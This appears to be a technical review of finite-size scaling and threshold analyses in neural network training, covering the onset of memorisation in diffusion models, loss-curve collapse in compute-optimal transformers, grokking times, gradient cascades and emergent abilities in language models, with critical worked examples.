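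A network with 4 million parameters began generating good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. The number of steps before it began copying training images was proportional to n. Bonnaire and colleagues plotted the share of copies against τ/n, the number of training steps per training image, and divided each curve by its own final value. The curves then coincided and began to rise at about 300 steps per image. With 1,024 training images, copying should therefore begin near 307,000 steps. In one such run, none of the generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million.

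Dividing by the final value makes every curve end at 1, so the meaningful agreement is in when copying begins. The copying curves came from runs of one to four million steps, so they can only show an onset at 300 steps per image for datasets of up to about 13,000 images. A run on 32,768 images lasted 11 million steps, or 336 per image, and its loss on new images was still close to its training loss.

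Wider networks started copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues tried widths W of 16, 32 and 64, which correspond to 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, and found

τ_gen ∝ 1/W and τ_mem ∝ n/W,

where τ_gen is the time at which good images appear and τ_mem the time at which copying begins. The width cancels in the ratio of the two times. With the measured constants, the ratio is about n/300, so a network trained on fewer than roughly 300 images would start copying before its images were good. With more images, there is a period in which the network produces good new images, and it gets longer in proportion to n.

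Larger datasets delay copying even when networks have seen each of their images equally often. Otherwise, a delay of 300 steps per image could mean that a network memorises an image after seeing it a certain number of times, since at 512 images per step it has by then seen each one about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by using the whole dataset at every step, for n between 128 and 512, so that the number of steps alone determined how often a network had seen each image. The delay was still proportional to n. The range is only a factor of four, but they found the same law for artificial data with n from 256 to 4,096.

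### Why the delay is proportional to the dataset

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same law and explained it with kernel regression, a method that behaves like a network in lazy training. The error of such a network splits into patterns called modes. Each mode shrinks as e^(−λτ), so the network needs about 1/λ steps to learn it. For modes that capture what the images have in common, λ hardly depends on n.

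Copying requires other modes. Suppose that the program has added only a little noise, of strength σ, to an image. A network that fitted the training set perfectly would pull the noisy image straight back to the training image it came from. To learn this pull, the network has to fit a small region around each training image, and each region carries only 1/n of the weight in the training loss. Favero and colleagues calculate that the average λ for such a pull is

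λ ≈ Cσ^k/n,

where C is a constant and k depends on the kernel (1 or 2 in their examples). The slowest part of the pull therefore takes at least about n/(Cσ^k) steps to learn. This is a lower bound, and it assumes that the training images are much further apart than σ. In small networks with one hidden layer, the measured time followed the same dependence on n and σ. Bonnaire and colleagues also derived two separate time scales, for a network whose first layer stays random.

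The kernel argument gives no reason to expect the onset to sharpen as n grows. If a single λ = c/n governed the pull, the network would have learned a fraction 1 − e^(−cτ/n) of it after τ steps. For every n, this fraction would take about 22 times as many steps to reach 90% as to reach 10%. The share of copies might rise more steeply than the pull, but if it depends only on that fraction, it is also a fixed function of τ/n.

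A later experiment supports this. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained networks on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After they rescaled the number of steps by n, the curves coincided until copying began and then separated. On the rescaled axis, the share of copies rose more slowly for larger datasets, whereas it should rise faster if the transition sharpens. The slope alone isn't conclusive, because it also falls if the final share of copies is lower. A better test would be to continue each run until the share levels off, then compare the steps needed to reach 10% and 90% of the final value.

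### Choosing when to stop

Because the onset is proportional to n, a researcher can measure it on a small dataset and calculate when to stop training on a larger one. Favero and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 500 million parameters. They defined the onset as the first step at which the loss on held-out images exceeded the training loss by a fixed amount. The onsets were fitted well by a power of n with an exponent close to 1. A fit to datasets of at most 2,048 images then predicted the onset for 16,384 images with an error of 12%. An error of about 0.05 in the exponent would produce the same discrepancy over this eightfold extrapolation.

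Stopping training near the onset also gave good images. The network trained on 16,384 images produced no copies at that point, and the statistics of its images matched those of the real ones better than at any other time in the run.

For example, suppose that copying begins after 5,000 steps with 512 images and after 20,000 steps with 2,048 (invented numbers). The onset has quadrupled along with the dataset, so the exponent is 1 and the predicted onset for 16,384 images is 160,000 steps. If each measurement has an independent error of 10%, there are two ways to work out the uncertainty:

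- If the researcher fits the exponent, the prediction has an error of about 30%, which gives a range from 120,000 to 210,000 steps.
- If the researcher trusts the kernel argument and fixes the exponent at 1, the error is only 7%, and the range is 150,000 to 170,000 steps.

A cautious researcher would stop at about 120,000 steps, or measure the onset at a third size to check the exponent.

The prediction also assumes that nothing else changes. People often use a larger network for a larger dataset, but under Bonnaire and colleagues' law, doubling the width halves the time before copying begins. In the example, that would move the onset to 80,000 steps, and a researcher who had planned to stop at 120,000 would end up with a model that copies.

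Batch size, the number of images per step, is harder to account for because the experiments disagree. Favero and colleagues report that the onset comes after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the full dataset. Marion and Wu tested batches of 16 to 128 images and found that the number of steps before the onset was inversely proportional to the batch size. If their rule held for all batch sizes, a network that used the whole dataset at every step would start copying after the same number of steps for every n, which contradicts the test by Bonnaire and colleagues. The cause of the disagreement isn't clear, since the experiments also differ in network, optimiser and range of batch sizes. It is safest to use the same batch size for the small and large datasets. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, should also stay fixed, because Marion and Wu found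 that raising it did not bring the onset forward in proportion.

At large enough n, the network may lack the capacity to memorise its dataset. A predicted stopping time would then be unnecessary, though the only harm in using one would be stopping sooner than needed.

An image that appears ten times in the training set carries ten times the weight in the loss, so the kernel argument implies that the network would learn to copy it in about a tenth of the time, when the overall share of copies could still be close to zero. Duplicates might help explain why earlier studies cited by Bonnaire and colleagues found that large image generators reproduce some of their training images, even though the linear law suggests that copying should take extremely long on datasets of that size. Marion and Wu think the linear law largely explains why large models rarely memorise, but these experiments used at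 most 32,768 images, while Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on about two billion.

A stopping time that avoids copies also doesn't guarantee the best images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu saw the images get better, then worse, then better again during a run, and they have no explanation for this.

### Loss curves of compute-optimal models

Model size can also serve as the size variable. With a fixed amount of compute, a researcher can train a small network on a lot of data or a large network on less. The compute-optimal choice is the combination that gives the lowest loss. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next token in small images or in records of chess games. For each size they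 estimated t*, the compute-optimal number of training tokens. They also estimated L₀, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. They then plotted

ℓ(x) = [L(xt*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀],

where L(t) is the loss after t tokens and x is the fraction of training completed. Since compute is proportional to the number of tokens for a given network, x is also the fraction of compute used. Every curve ends at ℓ = 1 when x = 1.

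The rescaled curves for different sizes nearly coincided. Qiu and colleagues compared their spread with the variation between repeated runs of one network from different random starts. The two were about equal with a constant learning rate. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves for different sizes agreed more closely than the raw curves from repeated runs, which they call supercollapse. In some cases this held for the whole second half of training.

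Different networks can agree better than repeats of the same network because Qiu and colleagues divided each curve by its own final value, which includes that run's random variation. Suppose that a run's loss above L₀ is 2% higher than average near the end of training and 1.8% higher at the end. After the division, only a difference of about 0.2% remains. A falling learning rate makes the last steps small, so they add little new noise and more of the variation cancels. Qiu and colleagues point out that the supercollapse would have disappeared if they had divided by the average final value of many runs. The close agreement still shows that any effect of model size left after the division is small, because the remaining spread includes it.

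### Why power laws collapse

With a constant learning rate, the loss curves roughly follow a sum of two power laws:

L(t, N) = L₀ + At^(−a) + BN^(−b),

where N is the number of parameters. The second term is the excess loss from limited training, and the third is the excess from limited model size. For a fixed amount of compute, which is proportional to tN, training on 1% more tokens means using a network about 1% smaller. The first change lowers the loss by about a% of At^(−a), and the second raises it by about b% of BN^(−b). At the compute-optimal point they cancel, so

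aAt^(−a) = bBN^(−b).

The training term at the end of the run is therefore always r = b/a times the size term, whatever the value of N. After a fraction x of training, it is larger by a factor of x^(−a). Dividing by the final excess gives

ℓ(x) = (rx^(−a) + 1)/(r + 1),

and N has dropped out. For example, let a = b = 0.5, so that the optimal number of tokens is proportional to N.

| | Small network | Network 4 times as large, 4 times the tokens | Network 4 times as large, 16 times the tokens |
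|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss from limited size | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Excess from limited training, a quarter of the way through | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Excess from limited training, at the end | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| ℓ a quarter of the way through | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

The first two networks have the same ℓ at every x. The last one has trained for too long relative to its size, so the balance between the two terms is different and its curve lies lower. Qiu and colleagues saw the same downward shift in the chess models when they made the number of tokens grow as N^1.2 instead of the estimated optimum, N^1.02. A collapse supports the growth law for t* but not its constant, because training every network for twice the optimal number of tokens would also keep the ratio between the terms the same for every size and give a collapse.

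The collapse also depends on the estimate of L₀. If the estimate in the example is 0.05 too low, all the excess losses rise by 0.05. A quarter of the way through training, ℓ is then 1.40 for the small network and 1.33 for the compute-optimal larger one, so the collapse fails.

A falling learning rate changes the shape of the curves, so the two power laws no longer fit. The curves still collapse because the learning rate depends only on x and changes the excess loss by nearly the same factor at every size. Qiu and colleagues derived this from a simple model of the noise in training. With one fitted coefficient, their model closely predicted the loss curves for several schedules and network sizes.

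This makes collapse a sensitive test of whether a researcher has scaled the training settings properly. In a simpler network, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width. The smaller networks' final losses barely changed, but the rescaled curves no longer coincided. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) extends the test to families of large language models. The models' loss curves collapse when the training settings are optimal for the amount of data, and a curve that departs from the others can reveal a numerical fault early in a run.

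### Collapse of a gradual change

The loss in these curves falls smoothly, and x = 1 is special only because the researcher planned to stop training there. The curves still collapse very closely, so a good collapse is not evidence of a transition.

A standard fit might not reveal the problem. The sum of two power laws can be rewritten as

L − L₀ = N^(−b) F[(1/t)N^(b/a)],

which is exactly the scaling form, with 1/t as the control parameter and a critical point at zero. In the example with a = b = 0.5, a fitting program would find ν = 1 and β = 0.5, which look like ordinary critical exponents. It would also report an excellent match between the curves. The only warning would be the critical point at zero, the sign of threshold rescaling, which here means an infinite amount of training.

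The onset of copying has the same form. The curves of Bonnaire and colleagues would collapse with a critical point at zero and ν = 1 if plotted against 1/τ, because the rescaled coordinate is n/τ. The exponent ν describes only how the onset moves as the dataset grows.

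## Grokking time near a threshold and gradient cascades across network sizes

Training time can also help to locate a threshold. If networks learn a rule only when a control parameter is on one side of some value, the time they need usually grows without limit as the parameter approaches that value. Researchers can estimate the threshold from this growth, even using runs some distance from it.

### A model with an exact grokking time

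In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2024, first circulated in 2022), Žunkovič and Ilievski calculated the grokking time for two very simple learners. In the simpler one, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and both become exponentially rarer farther from the gap between them. The learner has one parameter, b, and labels an input positive if it is larger than b. Any b inside the gap classifies every possible input correctly.

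Training moves b towards the average of the training inputs, x̄:

b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄)e^(−t),

where b₀ is the starting value. If b starts far above the gap, the training error vanishes when b drops below the lowest positive training example. The error on new inputs vanishes later, when b drops below ε, at

t₀ = ln[(b₀ − x̄)/(ε − x̄)].

In one example, b₀ is 21, ε is 1, x̄ is 0.7 and every positive training example lies above 6. The training error reaches zero after about 1.3 units of time and the test error after 4.2. If x̄ were 0.97, the test error would take 6.5 units to reach zero, and if x̄ were 0.997, it would take 8.8. Each tenfold reduction in the distance between x̄ and ε adds 2.3 units. At x̄ = ε the time is infinite, and for larger x̄ the parameter settles outside the gap, so some error always remains.

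This divergence is only logarithmic, because b always moves at the same relative rate and only the value it approaches changes. In the magnet where every moment interacts with every other, the rate falls to zero at the critical point, so the time diverges as a power of the distance from that point.

The long delay in the example is not typical of the model. Random training sets usually contain examples close to the gap, so the two errors vanish at almost the same time. Žunkovič and Ilievski produced the delay by moving every training example five units outwards. The model therefore shows one way grokking can happen, but it is weak evidence about why transformers grok.

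### What the exponents describe

Just before t₀, the test error falls in proportion to t₀ − t. Žunkovič and Ilievski call the power of t₀ − t, which is 1 here, a critical exponent and write it as ν. But it describes how the order parameter vanishes, so it corresponds to β in the scaling form.

In the second model, the two classes fill balls of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a perceptron separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. Near the end of training, the boundary cuts a thin cap off each ball. A cap of depth δ is about √δ wide in each of the other d − 1 directions, so its volume is proportional to δ × δ^((d − 1)/2). The error therefore vanishes as δ^((d + 1)/2), with an exponent of 1 in one dimension and 2 in three.

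This exponent doesn't involve system size. The transition is sharp because the data have a hard edge and the test error averages over infinitely many possible inputs. Žunkovič and Ilievski compare this averaging to the infinite limit in physics. Even a learner with one parameter has such a transition, so it doesn't require many parts to act together.

They also compared the theory with a harder task, predicting the next row of a cellular automaton, which is a line of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. When they trained only the last stage of their model, the exponents were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84 for three versions of the fixed first stage. An extension of the theory to data that pile up near the edge gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, based on the measured properties of the data. They consider two of the three cases reasonably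 close. However, they derived the formula behind these predicted values for a weaker pile-up than they measured in any of the three cases.

They also trained the whole model at three sizes, with internal matrices 10, 20 and 40 entries across. They aligned the error curves from about 1,000 runs at each run's transition, then averaged them. The averaged curve's shape depended only slightly on size, so there was no clear sign of sharpening. Penalties on large weights had a much bigger effect, lowering the exponent from about 2.5 to between 0.7 and 0.9.

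### Grokking times and training-set size

The ball model also predicts how grokking times vary between runs. With many training examples, the weight along the line joining the two balls settles quickly, while the other weights shrink at the slower rate λ + 1/(d + 2), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Some runs start with weights that let them reach zero error during the fast stage, and their delays vary with those starting weights. The other runs all have the same delay, so the distribution has two parts. Most of the automaton experiments also gave two peaks. Two groups of grokking times can therefore come from two relaxation speeds, without the two coexisting states of a first-order transition.

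Žunkovič and Ilievski attribute the idea of a critical training-set size to an earlier theory. They instead calculate the probability that a random training set leads to zero test error, and this probability rises smoothly with the number of examples. In the one-parameter model without a penalty, zero test error requires x̄ to lie between −ε and ε. With n examples per class, x̄ has a standard deviation of 1/√(2n), so the probability depends only on nε² when ε is small.

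If we define the critical size as the n at which half of the training sets succeed, it is about 0.23/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 2,300 examples per class. But 10% of training sets succeed with 79 examples per class, and reaching 90% takes about 13,500. The ratio between these two sizes is the same for every small gap, so the rise in the success rate doesn't get sharper as the gap shrinks.

### Estimating a threshold from training times

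The penalty on large weights can also act as the control parameter. In the one-parameter model, a penalty of strength λ makes b settle at x̄/(1 + λ). A training set whose average lies above the gap can then succeed if λ exceeds

λ_c = x̄/ε − 1.

The grokking time diverges as λ falls towards λ_c, which is 0.5 for x̄ = 1.5 and ε = 1. The value of λ_c depends on x̄, so it differs between training sets.

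Suppose that in a real network the time follows

t = A(λ − λ_c)^(−ν).

Here ν describes how the grokking time grows near the threshold, not how a transition narrows with size. Raising both sides to the power −1/ν shows that t^(−1/ν) is linear in λ and reaches zero at λ_c. A researcher could therefore measure times well above the threshold, where runs are short, and extend the line to zero to estimate λ_c.

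The estimated threshold depends heavily on ν. Suppose a network groks after 1,000 epochs at λ = 0.06 and after 500 at λ = 0.10. The threshold is 0.02 with ν = 1 and 0.047 with ν = 1/2. With ν = 2, the line reaches zero at a negative λ, which would mean that no threshold exists. More measurements would narrow the choice of ν, and those closest to the threshold, where runs are longest, would help most.

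### A power law over many settings

Kataria, in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted grokking times from 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers, trained on modular arithmetic. The result was

T ∝ H^(−0.27) P^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the network, P the amount of training data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes grokking happen about four times sooner, while doubling the width speeds it up by a factor of only 1.2.

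Unlike a law that diverges at a threshold, the fitted law gives a finite T for any positive amount of data. If T were instead proportional to 1/(P − P_c), it would become infinite at P_c. Near any given P, it would behave like P raised to the power −P/(P − P_c), which is −2 at twice the threshold, −5 at 1.25 times the threshold and −11 at 1.1 times. A power-law fit over a wide range could return about −2 and hide the divergence.

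The dependence can be much steeper. Power and colleagues measured a slowdown on their permutation task that corresponds to an exponent of about −10. Their task and network differ from Kataria's, but an exponent of −2 measured over many settings isn't reliable near a threshold.

Kataria's fit explains 73% of the variance (R² = 0.73). If the fit used logarithms of the times, as is usual for power laws, it roughly halves the scatter, so if times typically differed from their average by a factor of 10, they would still differ from the fitted law by a factor of about 3.3. Adding interactions between settings raises R² to 0.82, which suggests that the effect of one setting depends on the others and that no single set of exponents holds throughout.

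Kataria also reports a sharp boundary, at a weight decay of about 1.0, between configurations that grok and those that don't. The exponents therefore depend on how the fit treats runs that never grok. Leaving them out makes grokking time appear to grow more slowly than it does. In the invented example below, the true median time is proportional to P^(−2), individual runs typically differ from the median by a factor of two, and training stops after 10,000 epochs.

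| Training examples | True median time | Runs that grok before the limit | Median time of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,500 | 98% | 2,450 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 2% | 8,200 |

The runs that finish give a power of about −1.4 between the first two rows and −0.4 between the last two. The times seem to level off because no recorded time can exceed the limit of 10,000 epochs, whereas near a real threshold they should rise ever more steeply. A better method keeps the unfinished runs and records only that their times are longer than 10,000 epochs, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

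### A threshold in weight decay

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, looked directly for a threshold in weight decay. The main experiment trained a four-layer transformer with 0.82 million parameters on addition modulo 97, with 210 runs across 13 values of the weight decay strength λ. Almost no runs grokked at the lowest values. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.0, nearly all did, and grokking time fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At λ = 10, the network failed differently, and every head had the same attention pattern.

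Verma first fitted a logistic curve to the share of runs that grokked as a function of log λ. The curve's midpoint gave λ_c = 0.0158 (95% interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Verma then fixed λ_c at this value and fitted the power law in λ − λ_c to the 140 runs that grokked, which gave ν = 0.757 (interval 0.725 to 0.799).

The two fits are hard to reconcile. At the midpoint of the logistic curve, half of the runs grok before training stops, so the typical grokking time there is about equal to the training limit, but the power law makes it infinite. Both fits could be roughly right if each run has its own threshold, as in the one-parameter model, but then the power law can't use a single λ_c for all runs.

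The grokking times at large λ are also weak evidence for or against a divergence. The drop from 1,090 to 83 epochs corresponds to ν = 0.82 if λ_c is 0.0158, and to ν = 0.86 if there is no threshold. Only runs near the threshold can distinguish these cases, but the fit excludes many of those runs because they never grokked. Excluding them would lower the fitted ν, which may be why it is below 0.82.

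Verma notes that the interval for ν ignores the uncertainty in λ_c. For a run at λ = 0.02, the distance λ − λ_c is 0.0042 at the central estimate of λ_c, 0.0091 at the lower end of the interval for λ_c and zero at the upper end. The real uncertainty in ν is therefore larger than its interval.

### Threshold or time limit?

Verma also offers an explanation in which the threshold comes from the length of training. Weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate proportional to λ. If grokking requires the weights to cover 99% of the distance to their final size before training stops after T epochs, then

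λ_c = 4.6/(ηκT),

where η is the learning rate and κ is a constant fitted to a run at λ = 1. For T = 20,000, this gives 0.0124, inside the interval from the logistic fit. The agreement is loose, because requiring 95% instead of 99% gives 0.0081, and values of κ from five runs put the threshold anywhere between 0.012 and 0.028. But if the explanation is right, doubling the length of training would halve λ_c, and the threshold would disappear with unlimited training.

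A second experiment gives some support. Verma trained 280 networks of two sizes on four arithmetic operations for 10,000 epochs. For the smaller size, the threshold was λ = 0.0077. In the first experiment, the grokking times were 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2.0. A power law through those two points, with no threshold, reaches 10,000 epochs at λ = 0.0076.

The match may be a coincidence. For the 20,000 epochs that Verma uses in the relaxation argument, the same power law gives a threshold of 0.0034, far below the 0.0158 from the first experiment. Verma attributes the difference between 0.0158 and 0.0077 to the mix of tasks and the choice of weight-decay values. Repeating one experiment with several training limits would test more directly whether λ_c keeps falling in proportion to 1/T or levels off.

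None of this shows whether the transition sharpens with size. Verma compared networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters, but only at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and says that three values per size are too few for a data collapse. The values are a factor of ten apart, which is too far to locate the middle of the change or measure its width. The networks also had 4, 6 and 12 layers, so depth varied along with parameter count. In the second experiment, which used seven values of λ, the thresholds λ_c for the two smaller sizes were 0.0077 and 0.0128, with overlapping intervals, so Verma claims no law for how λ_c depends on size.

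### Gradient cascades on an artificial graph

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) applies finite-size scaling to gradients. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the error changes with that parameter, and it determines the size of the adjustment at each training step. The method draws on a model of earthquakes in which one slipping block passes stress to its neighbours and may make them slip too.

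1. A program assigns each of the network's N parameters to a point on a random graph, which is unrelated to the connections in the network.
2. It sets a cutoff that a tenth of the gradients exceed in magnitude.
3. Each parameter above the cutoff keeps 70% of its gradient and shares the other 30% equally among its neighbours on the graph, which may push some of them above the cutoff.
4. The program repeats the third step until no gradient exceeds the cutoff, for at most 20 rounds. The size of the cascade is the total number of updates this triggers.

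Wang trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six runs per size, and fitted the size of the largest gradient cascade to N^D, where N is the network size. If D is 1, the largest cascade grows in proportion to the network. D rose from about 0.90 before the networks learned their task to about 1.20 afterwards, which Wang interprets as a phase transition in the gradients.

The change in D has a modest effect over the sizes tested. From 81 to 2,001 parameters, the largest cascade per parameter shrinks by 27% if D = 0.90 and grows by 90% if D = 1.20. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because the cutoff guarantees about N/10 updates in the first round and the 20-round limit allows at most 20N. If a cascade includes all of these updates, its size must eventually grow in proportion to N, so D must approach 1 both before and after the transition. The measured values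 therefore describe only this range of sizes and can't be exponents of an infinite system.

Wang found that, over the whole of training, the largest cascade grew as N^1.00 and the average one as N^1.15. An average can't exceed the maximum, so these two laws can't both hold at large N. Wang also rescaled the distributions of cascade sizes by N^D and found that they roughly coincided. This is threshold rescaling of the cascade size, and it doesn't show that learning becomes more abrupt in larger networks.

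### Networks that learn at different times

Depending on their size, the networks learned their task between epochs 12 and 134. A fit of D at a single epoch in this range therefore mixes networks that have learned the task with others that haven't, and this alone can produce a change in D as large as the reported one. Suppose learning doubles the largest cascade at every size, and the four largest networks have learned while the four smallest have not. Fitting Wang's eight sizes would give D = 1.29, although the cascades are proportional to N both before and after learning. If only the four smallest had learned, D would be 0.71.

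Wang addressed the mixing problem well by splitting each run at its own transition and fitting the two parts separately. Across 10,000 bootstrap resamples, D was 0.90 ± 0.02 before the transition and 1.20 ± 0.02 after it. The difference remained when any one network size was left out.

The split may introduce a smaller bias. Wang recorded gradients every ten epochs, so a network that learns at epoch 12 has about two records before its transition, while one that learns at epoch 134 has about 14. The largest of 14 cascades tends to be larger than the largest of two. If the fit uses the maximum over each part of a run, the number of records could affect D. Using the same number of records on each side of the transition, at every size, would remove this bias.

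### The task and the controls

The task was XOR, in which the network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are only four possible examples, and Wang used all four for both training and testing. Training and test accuracy therefore rise together, and the network never memorises the training set without also generalising. Wang acknowledges that this is abrupt learning and not grokking in the usual sense, but regards the choice of task as a way to isolate the change in the gradients. The choice simplifies the experiment, but it also means that the change in D might accompany any successful training.

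A difference in how D was measured weakens the comparison with random gradients. For independent random gradients, D was 0.99 on five kinds of graph, and Wang takes this as evidence that D reflects the gradients and not the graph. But the 0.99 comes from the average cascade, while 0.90 and 1.20 come from the largest, and switching measures changed the exponent by 0.15 in the real networks.

Real gradients also have a pattern that the graph can disturb, unlike independent random gradients. On the kind of graph Wang used for training, a few points have many more neighbours than the rest, so it may matter which parameters occupy them. Randomly reassigning the parameters to the points would test this. If D still rose from 0.90 to 1.20, the cause would probably be the spread of gradient sizes rather than coordination between particular parameters.

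The cascades also affected training, because Wang updated the network with the redistributed gradients, which pointed about 30 degrees away from the original ones. Wang reports that a companion study found the same rise in D when the cascades were measured without affecting training. According to Wang, that study also found the rise in a transformer that grokked addition modulo 59 with a held-out set, but not in runs that failed to grok. These controls matter more to the claim about grokking than the XOR results, since XOR can't separate memorising from generalising.

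## Applying the method to language models

For networks trained on natural language, some researchers have proposed a scaling form for transitions without fitting it, and others have reported a transition at one or a few sizes. The strongest evidence would come from measuring an abrupt gain at several sizes and collapsing the curves, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Scaling forms without a fit

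Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, offers a template for the test. It writes a model's average score on some task as A_s(λ), where s is the size variable and λ the control parameter. Near a critical point λ_c,

A_s(λ) ≈ F[(λ − λ_c)s^(1/ν)] + s^(−ω) G[(λ − λ_c)s^(1/ν)].

This is the scaling form without a vertical factor, plus a correction term. Zhao fits no data, and the exponent for the transition's width is inconsistent. The width shrinks as s^(−1/ν) in the template but as s^(−ν) in a proposition on the next page. If ν is 2, doubling s narrows the transition by a factor of 1.4 under the first convention and 4 under the second.

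Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, state a scaling form as a hypothesis about finished models with roughly 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Their control parameter is depth, meaning the fraction of the layers that the text has passed through. Their order parameter measures how unevenly a layer's activity is spread over its d numbers:

Ω = 1 − (sum of absolute values) / (√d × root of the sum of squares).

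Ω is 0 when all the numbers have the same magnitude and close to 1 when a single number dominates. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the average of Ω jumped from 0.69 to 0.90 about 42% of the way through the layers. In an 11-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.63 to 0.81.

They estimated no exponents and showed no collapse. The reported values also don't fit the hypothesis well. With positive exponents, the scaling form implies that the order parameter before the jump is lower in the larger model, but it was higher. This mismatch isn't decisive because the models come from different families. In any case, a jump between the layers of a trained model is a different phenomenon from a sudden gain during training.

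### Transitions at one or a few sizes

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They tracked the length, variety and correctness of the words it generated. Several of these measures shifted together early in training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They studied only one model size, so their results can't show how the shift depends on size, which finite-size scaling requires.

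An earlier study, *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the necessary design. The researchers induced grokking in a one-layer transformer that classified film reviews as positive or negative, starting the weights at ten times their usual size. Accuracy on unseen reviews stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%.

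Zhu and colleagues defined the critical data size as the smallest training set with which a network fits its examples and reaches its best test accuracy. To see how it depends on width, they tested 16 hidden widths, from 16 to 256, at each of ten training-set sizes. Wider networks needed more data to reach 80% accuracy, but they fitted no exponent to this increase and didn't measure whether the climb in accuracy narrowed with width. They found the climb smoother than in modular addition, which is a comparison between tasks rather than network sizes.

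The direction of the shift is surprising because larger language models usually need less data to reach a given loss. The inflated starting weights may explain it. If the factor of ten stayed fixed as width grew, the wider networks would have been closer to lazy training and might therefore have needed more data.

Data mixing experiments vary a more natural control parameter, the share of the training text devoted to one kind of knowledge. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them even after long training, but above it the model memorised them rapidly. The proposed explanation is that a model with limited capacity lowers its overall loss most by ignoring the biographies until they are common enough. The critical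 share follows a power law in model size, which again describes how the threshold moves, but the same design could also test whether the transition sharpens as models grow.

The threshold sometimes barely moves as models get larger. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that Olsson and co-authors examined 34 transformers in 2022 and found that all those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. This shared onset doesn't show whether the change happens over a smaller range of tokens in larger models.

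Two studies from 2026 do collapse curves, but neither collapses an abrupt gain in a trained network:

- *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) rescales smooth learning curves with exponents measured from the text itself. For one model trained on children's stories, the curves collapsed best with an exponent β of about 0.65, whereas the text gave 0.88 ± 0.06. The predicted rate at which loss falls with data still agreed with the measured rate.
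- *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) has Binder cumulants for system sizes from 16 to 4,096 and values of ν between 2.5 and 2.75. Its "language model" is a random grammar, which involves no training.

### When each run either succeeds or fails

Most plots of emergent abilities show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each size. A seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The researchers trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high.

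As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A plot of a single seed jumps wherever that seed switches clusters. The high cluster did appear suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training on news mixed with questions from MMLU, with 80 runs for each proportion of questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The two groups also appeared in a continuous loss,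 so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. But much of the jump reflects learning to answer in multiple-choice form rather than learning the subject matter.

This pattern changes which statistics are useful. Suppose a run scores either 0 or 1, and succeeds with probability P(f, N) at control parameter f and size N. Then ⟨m²⟩ and ⟨m⁴⟩ both equal P, and the Binder cumulant is

U = 1 − 1/(3P).

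For a binary result that occurs with probability P, the variance is P(1 − P), which contains no information beyond P. The variance peaks at 1/4 for every size N, so the peak susceptibility grows in proportion to N, as at a first-order transition, even if P rises equally gradually at every size. The most common result is also poor evidence of a sudden transition, because it switches abruptly at P = 1/2 however gradually P rises. The useful test is therefore whether the curve of P against f gets steeper as N grows.

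The timing of a gain also varies between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned this at the two largest sizes, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

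In individual runs, the probability of the right answer jumped from one saved checkpoint to the next. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the gain by copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This is good evidence that the jumps reflect a real internal change, but the researchers didn't rescale the learning times or estimate an exponent.

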